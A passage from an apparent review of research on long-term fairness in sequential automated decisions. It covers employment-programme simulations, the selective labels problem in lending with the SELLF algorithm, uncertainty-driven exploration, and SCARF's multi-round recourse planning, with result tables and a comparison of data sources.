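| As in 2003 | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | No constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The original gap was 3.9 points, so the constrained score would have widened it slightly at the existing number of places. Extra places helped both sexes but closed most of the gap only when the score could reflect women's higher risk.

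The same method can test claims about efficiency. Austria's employment service planned to concentrate help on people with middling prospects, arguing that those with poor prospects would benefit too little. In the simulation, this policy produced the same overall rate of long-term unemployment as the Flemish one and a slightly larger gender gap.

The forecast assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the result, that programmes remain as effective as before, and that the agency does not start giving people programmes that nobody like them had received. It also assumes no feedback, so that the people who register as unemployed after the change resemble those who registered before it. Zezulka and Genin admit that this is strictly false, since some people who find work will lose it again, but they hope the effect is small. It may be small over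 one round of help. However, the assumption leaves out the process by which a gap grows over many rounds.

### When refused applicants disappear from the data

After deployment, an agency can compare the forecast with what happened, but often only for the people it accepted. A lender sees whether borrowers repay but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

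*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a fairness check limited to accepted people can miss a disparity. An equal opportunity check limited in this way always passes, because the approval rate among accepted applicants is 100 percent in every group.

A natural remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in repayment rates between two groups, the estimated difference is then

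$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the lender refuses and $\epsilon$ is the average error in predicting those people's repayment. Suppose the lender refuses 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, and underestimates the refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both. The estimated repayment rate is then 6 points too low for group 1 and 2 points too low for group 0. The estimated gap is wrong by 4 points even though the predictions are equally bad for both groups.

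Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, therefore keeps both the estimated disparity and the possible error from the predictions small. To limit the error, it accepts some applicants whom a stricter lender would refuse and learns from the results. The researchers compared it with an algorithm that only maximised reward and with one that had access to every true outcome.

| Simulated setting | Disparity: reward only | Disparity: sees all outcomes | Disparity: SELLF | Reward: reward only | Reward: SELLF |
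|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1,625 | 1,246 |
| Bail | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 999 | 991 |
| School preparation | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1,220 | 1,132 |

The measure of disparity differs between settings. In lending, fairness reduced the reward by nearly a quarter. In the school setting, no algorithm reached the target of 0.05, because the students' starting positions mattered more than who got a place.

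Counterfactual fairness avoids part of this problem because its definition does not refer to outcomes, but estimating the counterfactual gap and learning which policy works best still require outcome data.

In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out that lenders often have the least data on groups they used to exclude, and so make the least certain predictions about them. The paper suggests giving uncertain cases a better chance of a loan so that lenders can learn about them, and distinguishes this from favouring a group. But if group membership is the reason the lender is uncertain, the same applicant would have a different chance of a loan in another group, which violates counterfactual fairness. The paper also warns that random decisions may be unlawful in areas such as criminal justice, employment and essential financial services,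 because two similar people can get different results.

### Helping people meet an unchanged rule

Another way to narrow a gap is to help people satisfy the decision rule instead of changing it. Algorithmic recourse means telling someone what they could change to get a better decision, such as gaining a qualification or paying off a debt. Most research on recourse considers a single decision. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system called SCARF that plans help over several rounds within a fixed total budget.

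SCARF combines four models. One makes the decisions, another simulates how features develop over time, and a third works out how changing one feature affects others. The fourth plans each person's help, and the researchers train it to reduce a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference in approval rates between groups in each round
- the distance between the groups' distributions of features
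- the shortfall from a favourable decision for everyone.

The second quantity measures people's circumstances, so SCARF takes account of the kind of divergence the two calls produced. But it compares groups, and the distance between groups can be small even when the counterfactual gaps for individuals are large.

Gumucio and Zhang prove that spreading a budget over time is at least as good as spending it all at the end. Their proof assumes that people's features never change without help, so it does not cover disadvantages that arrive from outside in every round. Their own simulated data include features that change without help, at a different rate for each group. Early help may still be better in those conditions.

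In the reported results, SCARF balanced short-term and long-term fairness better than the alternatives, and repeating one-off recourse in each round could compound unfairness. SCARF's approach may face fewer legal objections than changing the decision rule, but it still raises the question of fair treatment, because someone has to decide who gets a share of a limited budget, and closing a gap may require giving more help to one group.

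### Which methods have been tried on real sequences?

Only the two studies of counterfactually fair reinforcement learning used real records of repeated decisions. Zezulka and Genin use Swiss records that follow people for three years, but they model a single allocation of help.

| Study | Where the data came from | What the researchers simulated or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Zhang | Invented applicants; Taiwanese credit records | Every round after the first |
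| Wang and colleagues | 12 weeks of PowerED records | States in the other group; results of the new policies |
| *A Distribution Mapping Approach* | PowerED and a study of medical interns | States in the other group; results of the new policies |
| Zezulka and Genin | Swiss employment records | Allocation under the new policy and its results |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Real starting data on credit, rearrest and exams | Every later change in people's features |
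| Lee and colleagues | Simulated data | The whole sequence |
| Gumucio and Zhang | Invented people; Taiwanese credit records | Every round after the first |

None of these studies put a new policy into use. Even in the PowerED analyses, a different program had chosen the calls, and the researchers used its records to estimate how patients would have fared under a fairer policy. A trial could assign some patients to each policy and measure their opioid risk directly, but researchers would still have to estimate how each patient would have fared in another demographic group.
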